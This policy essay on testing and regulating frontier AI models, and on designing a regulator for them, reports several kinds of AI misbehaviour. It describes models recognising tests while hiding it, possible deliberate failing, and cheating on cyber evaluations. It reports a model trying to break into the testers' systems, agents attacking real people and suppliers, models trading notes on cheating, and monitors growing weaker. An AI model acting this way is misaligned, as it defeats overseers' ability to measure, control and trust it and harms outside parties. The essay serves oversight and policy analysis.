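Officials with full access can still misjudge a model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the British institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model recognised tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but its output mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Testers who relied on those mentions would have missed nearly all the cases in which the model recognised a test.

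Clues that a model is being tested can be hard to remove. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform. The agent still worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. More realistic tests help for a while. Researchers built a simulated coding job that none of the models they tried could reliably tell from real use, though later models may learn to.

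A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, or deliberately fail it. Either would make the model look safer than it is. Neither problem undermines the Zero Energy result, because a model cannot break into a network without having the ability to do so. Tests are therefore better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe.

Chance creates the same imbalance between examiners and attackers. A model that succeeds in one of every five attempts to break into a network will fail twelve times in a row about 7 percent of the time. An examiner who saw only those failures might approve the model. An attacker paying $168 an attempt would need five attempts on average, or $840, to break in.

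Models also cheat on evaluations. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and it treats its count as a minimum because the detection system can miss some cases. In one test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems and set off a security alarm.

A more serious incident followed in the summer, when agents that the AI Security Institute had given internet access during a hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even the best public testers had made a mistake much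 like those of the companies they examine. But they published the mistake and stopped until they had made changes, which is roughly what one would want a regulator to require of a developer.

### Deciding before the next model arrives

In February 2026 the British institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At the newer rate, the length would about double in the five months it takes to build a network like Zero Energy, and grow about fourteenfold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect.

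The institute published a finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September and was testing the model's successor six weeks later. An agency that needed a year for each decision would be ruling on models that had already been replaced. But the Zero Energy test took only four days. A regulator could keep up if it built harder tests before it needed them and Congress decided in advance what should happen when a model passed one.

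Test results don't determine whether a model should be approved, so someone still has to decide. American officials apparently disagreed about Fable 5's safeguards in June even though they had access to the model. After Zero Energy, officials could have cited the same report to block GPT-6.2 Astra or to approve it with its safeguards on, depending on how cautious they were.

Delaying a model's release has limited value if a similar model will soon appear outside the regulator's reach. In a 2026 comparison, the AI Security Institute found that leading downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Blocking a closed model because of its hacking ability may therefore give everyone else only about half a year to repair their software, though that time could still be very valuable.

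### The penalty, and models that never leave the building

The last step is to impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose officials have an 80 percent chance of completing each of the four earlier steps: finding the model, getting access, measuring its abilities and deciding in time. If the chances are independent, officials would catch about 41 percent of violations (0.8⁴). If racing is worth $2 billion to a developer, the fine would then have to exceed $4.9 billion to deter it. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models would be about $2.1 billion at OpenAI's November revenue.

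A sales ban is a more credible threat. A month without sales could cost OpenAI up to $5.8 billion in revenue, and far more if its customers did not come back. But the company could still use the model internally.

Officials have the least information about how developers use their models internally. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that its models were exchanging notes on how to cheat. An inspector who visited twice a year would have had little chance of noticing. Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, and Britain's AI Security Institute has begun attacking these monitors to find their weaknesses, again with the companies' consent. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties such monitoring depends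 on are weakening.

### Private auditors, resident inspectors and better pay

Two of the December bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Private organisations can pay staff more and hire faster than a government, and Irregular's results suggest they can do the technical work. The usual objection is that auditors will try to please whoever pays them.

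A 2013 study by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues provides good evidence for this objection and for a remedy. They ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI, because there are few competent auditors and almost all of them want to work with the same handful of developers.

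SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with internal use, because resident evaluators could see models that a company never releases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Inspectors who spend years among a company's engineers can come to see things as the engineers do, so the commission limits how long they stay at one plant. The evaluators would also need to store what they learned, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models would attract hackers if gathered in federal computer systems.

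The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's preferred model for a regulator, relied too heavily on Boeing's employees, letting them do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later found that the arrangement had left employees with conflicting loyalties.

Paying testers more would help any of these schemes. Most specialists in the American civil service cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. A government could not match the highest offers, but it could come much closer. Two hundred testers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.13 percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The politics of paying a tester several times what a cabinet secretary earns are therefore a bigger obstacle than the money.

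Developers could fund government evaluations through a fee, as drug companies have done for American drug reviews since 1992. Those fees helped make reviews faster and now cover most of the review programme's cost, but critics worry that the agency has grown too attentive to the companies that fund it. Higher salaries would not stop government testers from leaving for AI companies, and a tester who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it.

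### Capture and political misuse

Rasser wants Congress to create a separate agency for AI security reviews, with its own emergency powers, enough money and safeguards against capture. He also wants allies to recognise each other's reviews, which is nearly the opposite of asking the companies to withhold models from the British. He answers people who expect companies to capture such an agency, or politicians to misuse it, by saying that both can already happen. He thinks the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed this.

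He is right that the present system is open to abuse, but an agency would not necessarily be less so. The power to license every frontier model would be more valuable to anyone seeking to abuse it than today's improvised powers are. Whether an agency did better would depend on its design.

Companies can capture a testing body without bribing it. A body that tests models only with the companies' consent has to keep their goodwill, and a harsh report might lead a company to withhold its next model. The British institute does not seem to have softened its findings. In the autumn of 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the institute's own incident. Still, outsiders can see only what the institute publishes. A legal right of access would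 remove this incentive to go easy on companies.

A regulator that answers to an elected president is harder for an industry to control but easier for the president to use against a critic. All three December bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Congress could instead create a board whose members serve fixed terms. Fixed terms have become a less reliable protection since 2025, when the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to keep members of two such boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

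Published standards limit both kinds of abuse, because a developer can show a judge that it met the same standard as a favored rival. But developers can train their models to pass a test they have seen, so officials have good reason to keep current tests secret. The NSA's classified benchmarks guard against this, but their secrecy also makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to check whether officials treated two companies alike.

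A partial solution is to publish a test once models have beaten it. The British institute released a technical report on the Zero Energy test network when it no longer distinguished between the strongest models. An American regulator could do the same, and have judges or outside experts with security clearances review its decisions until the tests are published.

Tests by a second government are another safeguard. If an American official failed a model because its developer had criticized the government, or passed a dangerous one as a favor, British testers with the same model might reach a different result and publish it. They would need to get the model before its release to do this in time to matter.
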